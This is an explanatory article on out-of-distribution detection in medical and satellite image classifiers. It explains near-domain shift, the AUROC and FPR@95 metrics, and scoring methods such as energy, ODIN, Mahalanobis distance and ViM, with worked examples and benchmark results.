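# Out-of-distribution detection in medical and satellite image classifiers: why standard scores become unreliable under near-domain shift

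## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what is a near-domain shift?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labeled images and assume that later images will resemble them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the classifier to check that assumption. It flags any new image that differs too much from the training data for the label to be reliable.

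Images from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Images from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as images of a tumour type missing from the training set or satellite scenes from a region it doesn't cover. Some OOD images are easy to spot, like a photograph of a cat among X-rays. Those that closely resemble the training images are harder to detect. This case is called near-OOD, or near-domain shift, and it comes up often in medical and satellite imaging. Two types of tumour under the same stain can look almost identical, and so can two kinds of vegetation seen from orbit.

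### From image to label

The network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and turns it, layer by layer, into shorter lists of numbers. The list at a hidden layer, usually the last one before the output layer, is called the image's feature vector, or its features. The output layer combines the features into one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier outputs the first label.

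No step in this chain allows for "none of the above". *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that separates the two most common subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If the classifier is given a slide of glioblastoma, a brain tumour, its two probabilities will still add up to 1, and they need not be near 50–50. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, and an unfamiliar image can happen to produce a wide gap, so the classifier may assign 99% probability to a meaningless answer.

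*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes failures of this kind as silent. The software reports no error, and the wrong label can pass into a diagnosis. Maps can also fail silently. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) notes that global models often lose much of their performance in regions with little data, such as sub-Saharan Africa. The finished map still shows a land-cover class in every cell, and these regions are also likely to have few of the ground records that would expose a mistake.

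### A score and a threshold

A detector adds a scoring function S(x), which gives image x a single number, and a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 40 methods on natural photographs, treats an image as OOD if S(x) is at least λ and as ID otherwise. Kahya and colleagues reverse the scale, so that a high score marks a familiar image. The direction makes no substantive difference, but it can confuse anyone who compares code from two papers.

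The scores mostly reuse numbers the classifier already produces. A softmax-based score uses logits or probabilities. A feature-distance score measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning developers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

Choosing the threshold λ is difficult because developers usually have only ID images and can't anticipate every kind of OOD image. A common practice, which Kahya and colleagues follow, is to set λ so that 95% of ID images pass and the other 5% are falsely flagged as OOD. This doesn't determine how many OOD images the detector will catch, which developers can learn only by testing it on real OOD images.

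After scoring an image, the software can accept the label, reject the image or refer it to a person. Hong and colleagues favour handing control to a human expert. Rejection would probably be enough for a scan of the wrong organ, but rejecting an image of a possible rare cancer would discard the case that a pathologist most needs to examine.

### Covariate shift, semantic shift, and how far is far

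Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, formally define the two usual kinds of shift. Let P(x) be the distribution of images, and P(y|x) the distribution of labels y for a given image x. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same, so the images look different but belong to the same classes. Under semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that are not in the training set. Hong and colleagues give the example of a classifier for colour photographs of dogs and cats, for which a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift and a photograph of a frog is a semantic shift.

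Shifts also differ in size, and the table divides them into three levels. The histology examples come from *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical image benchmarks (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), and the satellite examples from Ekim and colleagues.

| Step | Histology slide | Satellite scene |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes, new appearance | Same tumour type, new scanner | Same land cover, new season |
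| New class, similar appearance | Another tumour type, same stain | Land-cover class absent from training |
| Plainly different source | Different stain | Different sensor |

Gutbrod and colleagues based the histology steps on MIDOG, a collection of 503 images of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine pink-and-purple stain. Their classifier labels each 50-by-50-pixel crop as containing a dividing cell, a lookalike, or neither. They treat images as covariate-shifted ID if they differ from the training data mainly in the scanner, and as near-OOD if they show other tumour types, some of them from dogs. The far-OOD images show cervical cells under AgNOR, a stain that picks out regions inside the cell nucleus, and breast cells under the Pap stain.

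For satellite images, Ekim and colleagues use EuroSAT, which has 27,000 images in ten land-use and land-cover classes. They create a covariate shift by training on western Europe and testing on eastern Europe. They create a semantic shift by holding out one class, such as sea and lake, and training on the other nine. They call both shifts near because the images still come from the same satellite source. They call a shift far if it involves a different platform, sensor or type of imagery.

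There is no agreed way to measure how near a shift is. Kahya and colleagues judge nearness by anatomy and tissue structure. For their lung classifier, rare lung cancers are "very near", and adenocarcinomas of the breast, colon or pancreas are near because they share the same gland-like growth. Glioblastoma and melanoma are far, and slides stained with antibodies (immunohistochemistry) are "very far". Zhang and colleagues sort test images by content when the classifier has only ten classes of small photographs. They found no clear way to do this for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, so they sorted those test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, which makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD on ImageNet by construction.

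How far a shift is from the training data also doesn't determine what kind of shift it is. An antibody-stained slide of an ordinary lung adenocarcinoma looks nothing like the training slides but belongs to a known class, whereas a rare lung cancer is a new class that looks almost the same as the known ones. The second case is the dangerous one, and Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, which covers image and label together, helps explain why. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. A tumour outside the label list qualifies however ordinary it looks, because that pairing of image and label never occurs in training, but the detector receives only the image.

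When a new class looks the same as a known one, no image-based score can distinguish them. Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that are new to an ImageNet classifier, and they left out pairs such as viola and violin, which people can hardly tell apart unless the two instruments are side by side.

### Does a slide from a new scanner count as unfamiliar?

Researchers disagree about where the lines between these categories fall, and even the distinction between covariate and semantic shift can be unclear. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual animal and the shift is covariate. The histology examples are ambiguous in the same way. The labels "dividing cell" and "lookalike" also apply to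 a dog's tumour, so on a strict reading another tumour type in MIDOG need not be a semantic shift. Gutbrod and colleagues treat it as one because the type of cell has changed.

Suppose a hospital replaces its slide scanner. The patients, tumours and stain stay the same, but the colours in the images change slightly. Should the detector flag the new slides?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag an image for covariate shift alone. In what they call the full-spectrum setting, they add covariate-shifted images to the ID test set, so a flag on the new scanner's slides counts as a false alarm. First, they argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something unknown. Second, if the classifier withholds its answer on flagged images, flagging every shifted image wastes any ability it has to classify them correctly.

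Gutbrod and colleagues accept that this setting has value, but they want the detector to separate covariate-shifted images from ID ones, and they measure that ability on its own. Their benchmark therefore counts flagging the new slides as correct. They argue that medical training sets are often small and privacy rules restrict access to more data, so a classifier that works with every scanner may not be achievable. Knowing that the scanner has changed could then be more useful than trying again to make the classifier robust.

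Hong and colleagues object to the two-way split. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes two lung conditions on chest X-rays. Its unfamiliar inputs are a CT slice of a patient with one of those conditions and a low-contrast X-ray of a similar patient. Neither image shows a new class, so both would count as covariate shifts. But the classifier may well classify the X-ray correctly, while its output on the CT slice is meaningless. They therefore add a third category, contextual shift, for changes in imaging modality or body region, and keep covariate shift for changes in view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group. They don't list a change of scanner, but it fits most naturally under acquisition protocol. Their detector should flag an image that deviates far from the training data through any of the three kinds of shift, and staff can use images with a covariate shift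 to update the classifier. The hospital would therefore flag the slides if their colours differed enough from the training data, then add them to the training set.

Gutbrod and colleagues considered this scheme but kept the older one, except that they move images to near-OOD when a change of context is large enough to make the classifier's answers unreliable. CT scans of patients from their brain MRI dataset count as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged, whereas a different type of MRI scan remains covariate-shifted ID.

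Another definition ignores where the data came from. In failure detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, an image is ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD if it does not. The detector should then flag only the slides that the classifier gets wrong, whichever scanner produced them.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether the hospital knows how accurate the classifier is on the new scanner. If tests have shown that it is accurate, flags on those slides waste a pathologist's time. If nobody has tested it, a flag may be the only warning that the old accuracy figures no longer apply.

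### AUROC and FPR@95

Most studies report a detector's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images the detector flags against the share of ID images it wrongly flags as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID image. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate OOD images as more familiar than ID images.

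For example, suppose that four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD images score 2.5, 3.5 and 5, where a higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. Pairing each OOD image with each ID image gives twelve pairs. The OOD image at 2.5 outscores two ID images, the one at 3.5 outscores three, and the one at 5 outscores all four. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 75%. Changing the 5 to 500 would not affect AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

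AUROC compares two groups, so the dispute over which images belong in each affects the result. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 76.02% for the maximum softmax probability, a score that uses the classifier's highest probability as its measure of familiarity. With the same classifier and score, the AUROC falls to 60.79% when covariate-shifted images are added to the ID group.

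AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. The example has only four ID images, so accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, which puts the threshold just above 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD images at 2.5 and 3.5, so FPR@95 is two out of three, or 67%. In a more realistic case with 1,000 familiar slides, ten unfamiliar ones and an FPR@95 of 40%, the detector catches six of the ten unfamiliar slides and also flags 50 familiar ones.

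FPR@95 is ambiguous because papers differ on which class they call positive. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as ID. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Taken literally, their FPR@95 is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. For the same seven scores, catching all three OOD images requires a threshold of 2.5, which also flags the ID images at 3 and 4, so FPR@95 is 50% instead of 67%. Gutbrod and colleagues also call OOD positive, but they set the threshold where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Two FPR@95 figures are comparable only if the 95% refers to the same group of images in both. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the same pairs in the right order.

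## How do softmax-based and feature-distance scores work?

Softmax-based scores and feature-distance scores can disagree about an image because the output layer reduces hundreds of features to a few logits. An image with very unusual features can still produce ordinary logits, while the classifier can be undecided about an image whose features are fairly ordinary.

A classifier with two labels and two features is enough to show both cases. Suppose the classes are equally common and an image's features, x₁ and x₂, follow a Gaussian distribution centred on (−2, 0) for class 1 and (2, 0) for class 2. Both classes have a variance of 1 in every direction, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix. Bayes' rule then gives class 2 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4x₁)), which a classifier can produce exactly with the logits −2x₁ and 2x₁. The probability doesn't depend on x₂ because x₂ has the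 same distribution in both classes.

Suppose the classifier receives three new images. The first, with features (1, 0), is an ordinary member of class 2. The second, with features (2, 6), matches the middle of class 2 on the first feature but lies six standard deviations away on the second feature. The third, with features (0.2, 0.5), falls between the two classes. The second and third images both show tumours missing from the training set.

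### Maximum softmax probability

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest score, which is the classifier's highest probability for an image. The detector flags the image if this score is below a threshold.

The method assumes that a classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so only the ranking of the scores matters. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. The score can still work in such a case if real digits get even higher probabilities.

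In the example, the ordinary image at (1, 0) has a confidence of 0.982. A threshold of about 0.85 accepts 95% of familiar images. The image at (0.2, 0.5) has a confidence of 0.69, so the detector flags it. The image at (2, 6) has a confidence of 0.9997, higher than the ordinary image's, so the detector accepts it.

### Energy

Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, it ignores their overall level: logits of 2 and −2 give the same probabilities as logits of 10 and 6. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. For logits l₁ to lₙ it is

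E(x) = −T · log(exp(l₁/T) + … + exp(lₙ/T)),

where T is a temperature, usually 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to the largest logit with its sign reversed. Logits of 2 and −2 give an energy of −2.02, and logits of 10 and 6 give −10.02. A low energy marks a familiar image.

Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In their example, a photograph from the training distribution and an unfamiliar picture of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

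The energy score relies on energy being low where training images are common. Liu and colleagues argue that training produces this pattern because it lowers the energy of the training images. But the training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing the loss, so the loss does not determine how low the energy is.

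In the example, the logarithm of the true image density equals minus the energy, minus (x₁² + x₂²)/2, plus a constant. The quadratic term is missing from the energy. It is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect the classification. At (2, 6) this term is 20, which makes the image extremely improbable. Without it, (2, 6) has an energy of −4.00 and looks more familiar than the ordinary image, whose energy is −2.02. Energy does flag (0.2, 0.5), which scores −0.77, above the 95% cut-off of −1.02. Because one logit is always the negative of the other in this example, energy ranks all images in the same order as maximum softmax probability.

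### ODIN

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which keeps the maximum softmax probability but adds temperature scaling and input perturbation.

The detector first runs the image through the network and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the largest probability. It then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises that probability:

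x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p(x)),

where p(x) is the largest softmax probability and ∇ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The network processes the altered image x̃, and the detector divides the new logits by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000, before applying softmax. The largest resulting probability is the score. Liang and colleagues assume that the nudge raises the confidence of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones.

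With only two labels, temperature alone can't change the ranking of images, because the larger probability rises with the gap between the two logits at any temperature T. With more labels, the ranking can change, because a high temperature gives the smaller logits more influence. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the perturbation pushes nearly every prediction close to full confidence, and that a suitable temperature spreads the scores out again, making a threshold easier to choose.

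Applying ODIN to the example requires treating the two features as pixels. A nudge of 0.1 moves x₁ away from zero and leaves x₂ unchanged, because x₂ has no effect on the logits. The gap grows by 0.4 for all three images, so their order stays the same and (2, 6) still passes. The increase is the same for each image because the example's logits are linear. In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image, and ODIN depends on that variation.

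### Mahalanobis distance

None of these scores can flag (2, 6), because the logits carry no trace of x₂. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back to the features and measured the distance to the nearest class. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the training features of each class i to get its mean, μᵢ.
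2. Subtract from every training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.
3. For a new image with features f, compute (f − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μᵢ) for each class and keep the smallest value.

The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance, and a large value marks an image as OOD. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

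With the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. It is 1 for the image at (1, 0), 36 for (2, 6) and 3.49 for (0.2, 0.5). About 95% of familiar images have a squared distance of at most 5.99 from their class mean, so the detector flags (2, 6) and accepts (0.2, 0.5). The image at (0.2, 0.5) is also within the normal range of class 1, with a squared distance of 5.09 from that mean. Because it fits both classes, the classifier is unsure about it even though its distance is normal.

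The result depends on both the image and the covariance of the training features. If their variance along x₂ were 9, the squared distance of (2, 6) would be 36/9 = 4, and the detector would accept it.

Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix because there are usually too few images per class to estimate separate matrices, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. For 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. However, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, write the formula with a separate matrix for each class, so two detectors called "Mahalanobis" may give different scores.

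The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that if the features are distributed this way, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are far from Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" follow such a distribution.

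In support, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but it tells us less about the edges of each class's feature distribution, where the detector has to set its threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a formal normality test to their own network's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

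### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption about shape. Their detector stores the features of all training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th nearest of them. They used k = 50 for a ten-class set of small photographs and k = 200 for a similar set with 100 classes. The method still assumes that unfamiliar images land where training images are sparse. It needs no covariance matrix, whose inverse can be numerically unstable, but it needs the stored features whenever it runs.

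On the example's raw features, the nearest-neighbour distance behaves much like the Mahalanobis distance. The image at (2, 6) has almost no training images within a distance of 2, while the one at (0.2, 0.5) has many.

But Sun and colleagues first divide each feature vector by its length, a step they report is essential to good results. This leaves only the vector's direction. In the example, (2, 6) becomes (0.32, 0.95) and (0.2, 0.5) becomes (0.37, 0.93). The two unfamiliar images now lie in nearly the same direction, which few training images share, so they get almost the same score. Normalization can also hide an outlier. An image at (20, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 324, but it normalizes to (1, 0), the most typical direction for class 2.

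### Residual

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bases its score on the directions in which training features hardly vary. It does so because logits omit some of the information in the features. A classifier with two labels and 512 features computes its softmax probabilities from one weighted combination of those features, so the features can change in 511 other directions without affecting its confidence. *ViM* cites earlier work that altered images heavily while confining the change in features to directions the output layer ignores. The images no longer resembled the training data, but the classifier remained confident.

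To compute the Residual score, the detector first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no constant term. It finds the D directions along which the training features spread most from that origin, which together form the principal space. It then removes the part of the new image's features that lies in the principal space and measures the length of what is left:

Residual(x) = ‖f − (part of f in the principal space)‖.

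A long remainder suggests an OOD image, on the assumption that familiar images stay close to the principal space. The number of dimensions kept, D, is set by convention. *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues' suggestion of keeping 1,000 dimensions for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048, and half the number of features for smaller networks.

In the example, the average squared value of the training features is 5 along x₁, where the distance between the classes adds to the spread, and 1 along x₂. With D = 1, the principal space is therefore the x₁ axis, and the Residual score is the absolute value of x₂. The score is 0 for the ordinary image, 6 for (2, 6) and 0.5 for (0.2, 0.5). The 95% cut-off is 1.96, so Residual flags only (2, 6).

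This score doesn't use class information. Wang and colleagues think this makes it weak at telling apart closely related categories, where it matters which class an image most resembles.

### ViM, a combination of Residual and energy

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the Residual score with the logits. It multiplies the Residual score by a constant α and treats the product as the logit of an extra, imaginary class. It then applies softmax to all the logits and uses the imaginary class's probability as the score. Wang and colleagues set α by dividing the average largest logit on training images by the average Residual score on the same images. Without this scaling, the Residual score could be too small to noticeably affect the softmax probabilities.

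The score ranks images in the same order as

α · Residual(x) − log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ)),

which is the scaled Residual plus the energy at a temperature of 1. A large residual or small logits make an image more suspicious.

In the example α is about 5.06. The table gives the scores of the three images, with ViM in the form just shown.

| Score | Ordinary (1, 0) | Unfamiliar (2, 6) | Unfamiliar (0.2, 0.5) | Range that accepts about 95% of familiar images |
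|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.69 | Above 0.85 |
| Energy | −2.02 | −4.00 | −0.77 | Below −1.02 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 36 | 3.49 | Below 5.99 |
| Residual | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | Below 1.96 |
| ViM | −2.02 | 26.3 | 1.76 | Below 6.5 |

ViM flags (2, 6) but accepts (0.2, 0.5), even though energy alone would have flagged it. Adding two scores lets a reassuring value on one offset a suspicious value on the other. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead apply a Mahalanobis threshold first, then a softmax threshold to whatever passes, which would flag both unfamiliar images here. This also causes more false alarms, because each threshold rejects some familiar images that the other would accept.

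ViM also accepts the image at (20, 0). The image's residual is 0 and its largest logit is 40, so ViM scores it as more in-distribution than almost any training image. Only a score that measures distance along the horizontal axis can flag it.

### When two images have the same features

If the network gives another unfamiliar tumour the features (1, 0), the same as the ordinary image, its confidence is 0.982 and its squared distance is 1. Any score computed from these features alone gives both images the same value, so no formula or threshold for such a score can separate them. If a set of unfamiliar images had the same distribution of features as the familiar ones, every such score would have an AUROC of 50%.

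The features of the image at (2, 6) differed from those of the training data, and the difference disappeared only when the network computed logits from the features. Here the difference disappears before the last hidden layer, though the pixels of the two images may still be quite different.

A network trained for a narrow task can lose information in this way. The usual training loss falls when the network gives the correct label a higher probability, so it favours features that help to separate the labels. It doesn't force the network to discard other information, but it also doesn't penalize the network for mapping images that differ in some other respect to the same point. For example, the lung cancer classifier of Kahya and colleagues could do much of its job by detecting whether the tissue forms glands. Colon adenocarcinoma also forms glands, so if the network kept little other information,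 a slide of colon cancer would have the features of an ordinary lung adenocarcinoma.

The evidence for this on medical images is indirect. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to identify surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder removal, using only frames without smoke, and then tested detectors on smoky frames. Moderate smoke was hard to detect and often covered only areas without instruments. They infer that the network barely encodes smoke in those areas. They expect that a network trained to identify organs would encode it more strongly, but they did not train one.

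Berger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then gave it X-rays showing fractures. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's features, the fractures overlapped heavily with the two known conditions. This doesn't prove that the features coincide, because the plot reduces many dimensions to two. The overlap shrank after ODIN's perturbation, so some of the difference was still recoverable from the images. ODIN can recover it because it also uses how the network responds to small pixel changes, which may differ even between two images with identical features.

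### MDSEns, a Mahalanobis distance over many layers

A difference that has vanished by the last hidden layer may still be present in earlier ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also proposed a version of their score that uses many layers. Gutbrod and colleagues call this version MDSEns.

An early layer produces a stack of maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. The detector averages each map to a single number, which gives one feature vector per layer. Each layer has its own class means and its own shared covariance matrix. For a new image, the detector finds the nearest class at layer j, nudges the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to that class, and computes the negative squared distance Mⱼ. The final score is a weighted sum,

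α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … ,

with one weight per layer, and a high value marks a familiar image.

The class means and covariances come from training images alone, but Lee and colleagues fit the layer weights by logistic regression on a validation set of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. The regression gives large weights to the layers that best separate the two groups and weights near zero to layers that don't help.

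The weights therefore depend on the OOD examples. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, early layers respond to edges, shapes and colours. If the OOD examples come from a different slide scanner with slightly different colours, the regression will probably give the early layers more weight. The detector will then be good at spotting new scanners but may miss a new tumour type from the old scanner. If the OOD examples were instead new tumours from the old scanner, the early layers might receive almost no weight.

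### Which scores need OOD examples for tuning?

Maximum softmax probability and energy at a temperature of 1 have no settings apart from their thresholds. The basic Mahalanobis score needs only the training images and their labels. Residual and ViM need a value for D, for which a convention exists, and ViM also computes α from training images. The nearest-neighbour score needs a value for k. Developers can set the threshold for all of these scores from ID images alone. Liu and colleagues also describe retraining the classifier with energy, which uses a large collection of outlier images.

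The original versions of ODIN and MDSEns use OOD examples. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and perturbation size that worked best on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, then tested on the remaining images from the same dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images appears to make little difference.

Developers often lack OOD images, so Lee and colleagues also tuned ODIN and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score on adversarial images, which are ID images with small pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier. This sometimes worked almost as well as tuning on real OOD images and sometimes failed badly. In one test, a network trained on 100 classes of small photographs had to reject pictures of house numbers while accepting 95% of ID images. The Mahalanobis score rejected 91.9% of the house numbers when tuned on real house numbers and 41.9% when tuned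 on adversarial images. ODIN dropped from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% rejected by plain maximum softmax probability.

A benchmark can also use OOD examples to tune methods that don't strictly need them. Gutbrod and colleagues pooled validation images from all the near-OOD datasets in each of their benchmarks and tuned the methods' settings on the pool. The test images were separate, but they came from the same datasets. A hospital that installs a detector can't tune it this way because it doesn't know which unfamiliar tumours it will encounter. Anthony and Kamnitsas also optimized ODIN and two related methods on OOD data, and they present those results as an upper bound.

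## Do rankings from natural-image benchmarks hold on medical images?

Researchers first tested most of these scores on photographs, and most evidence since 2020 suggests that the resulting ranking does not carry over to medical images. If it did, a hospital could use a public benchmark of photographs to choose a detector. The medical studies also disagree about which score is best.

### Early tests on X-rays, retinas and histology

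Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, ran one of the first broad comparisons. They used four sets of familiar images: frontal chest X-rays, lateral chest X-rays, retinal photographs, and lymph node histology images. For each set, they collected up to three kinds of OOD images. Some were unrelated to the task, such as handwritten digits. Others were wrongly prepared, such as a side view given to a classifier of frontal X-rays. The hardest were correctly taken images of a disease missing from the training set.

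For the frontal X-rays, the classifier learned ten of the fourteen findings in a public dataset. The other four, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs, served as unseen diseases. The detectors could learn from OOD examples, but the test used different OOD images. For example, a detector's threshold might be tuned on nodules and then tested on collapsed lungs. This is closer to a hospital's situation than tuning and testing on the same disease.

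Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Many methods performed well on unrelated and wrongly prepared X-rays and retinal images, but no method was significantly more accurate than guessing on unseen diseases in either chest X-ray evaluation. Cao and colleagues had no unseen-disease images for histology, so their results don't cover new tumour types.

Averaged over all the tests, the most accurate detector was a simple classifier trained to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD examples. Mahalanobis distance also did well. Cao and colleagues report that their best methods were almost the reverse of those in a 2018 natural-image study by Shafaei and colleagues, although the two studies shared code for the methods they had in common. Cao and colleagues had searched widely for good settings, and they attribute the reversal to the different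 data and tasks.

However, eight of the eleven tests behind this average used unrelated or wrongly prepared images, so the reversal is little evidence about near-OOD detection. On unseen chest diseases, no method reliably beat guessing, so the methods could hardly be ranked.

Berger and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2021 by running the same methods on photographs and chest X-rays. For photographs, they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD images. For X-rays, they trained two classifiers, each on a different pair of conditions. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs. The deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks.

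| Score | CIFAR-10; house numbers are OOD | Enlarged heart or collapsed lung; fractures are OOD | Lung opacity or pleural effusion; fractures and pneumonia are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of these scores on photographs and the worst in the first X-ray test. In the second X-ray test it beat maximum softmax probability but was barely better than chance. ODIN led both X-ray tests by a wide margin, and almost all of its advantage came from the small change it makes to the pixels. Its temperature scaling alone gave the same AUROC as maximum softmax probability in the first X-ray test and a slightly lower AUROC in the second.

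Berger and colleagues tested whether Mahalanobis distance had failed because the X-ray network produced too many features. The layer they used produced 401,408 features per X-ray, compared with 40,960 per photograph. They reduced the number of features by pooling neighbouring values, but AUROC fell from 60.2% to 56.3% or lower. They concluded that the number of features was not the main cause.

The study also changed both the type of image and how closely the OOD images resembled the training images. House numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, whereas a chest X-ray with a fracture looks much like any other chest X-ray. The ranking may have changed because of this closer resemblance rather than because the images were medical. A fairer comparison would use near-OOD images in both domains.

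### OpenMIBOOD: three benchmarks and 24 scores

OpenMIBOOD, which Gutbrod and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, makes it possible to compare rankings on natural and medical images. It tests 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets, grouped into three benchmarks that each have their own classifier and familiar images.

| | Histology (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
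|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Dividing cell, lookalike, neither | Six instruments, no instrument | Healthy, Alzheimer's disease |
| Familiar images | 2,328 crops from 50 slides | 4,660 frames from six videos | 1,232 scans |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Other scanners | Smoke | Another scanner, another type of MRI |
| Near-OOD | Other tumour types | Other instruments and operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
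| Far-OOD | Other stains and tissue | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | Heart and abdomen MRI |
| Familiar test images | 251 | 427 | 181 |
| Classifier's F1 score | 81.88% | 80.08% | 73.65% |

The F1 score combines how many of a class's members a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. None of the three classifiers is close to perfect, even on familiar images.

Gutbrod and colleagues started the histology and surgery networks with weights learned from ImageNet photographs, and the brain network with weights learned from videos of human actions. They then trained every layer on the medical images and kept the version of each network with the highest F1 score on separate validation images.

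Gutbrod and colleagues trained each classifier with only one random seed, so their results don't show how much AUROC would vary between runs. The familiar test images are also few, and all 427 surgical frames come from a single operation, according to their appendix. If that operation looked unlike the four used for training, its frames would seem unfamiliar to the classifier, and every OOD dataset would be harder to separate from them.

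Gutbrod and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on near-OOD images. This could also help ODIN and several newer methods, but not maximum softmax probability, which has none to tune.

### What the averages show

The next table compares average near-OOD results across the three medical benchmarks with those on ImageNet, all in percent. SCALE is a newer score that rescales an image's features before computing the energy.

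| Score | Medical AUROC | Medical FPR@95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.14 | 11.97 | 54.48 |
| ViM | 80.74 | 48.79 | 72.08 |
| Residual | 79.82 | 49.94 | 48.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.61 | 51.29 | 55.44 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.58 | 62.62 | 71.10 |
| SCALE | 59.67 | 78.67 | 81.36 |
| ODIN | 54.23 | 86.91 | 74.75 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.19 | 91.71 | 76.02 |
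| Energy | 48.81 | 92.33 | 76.35 |

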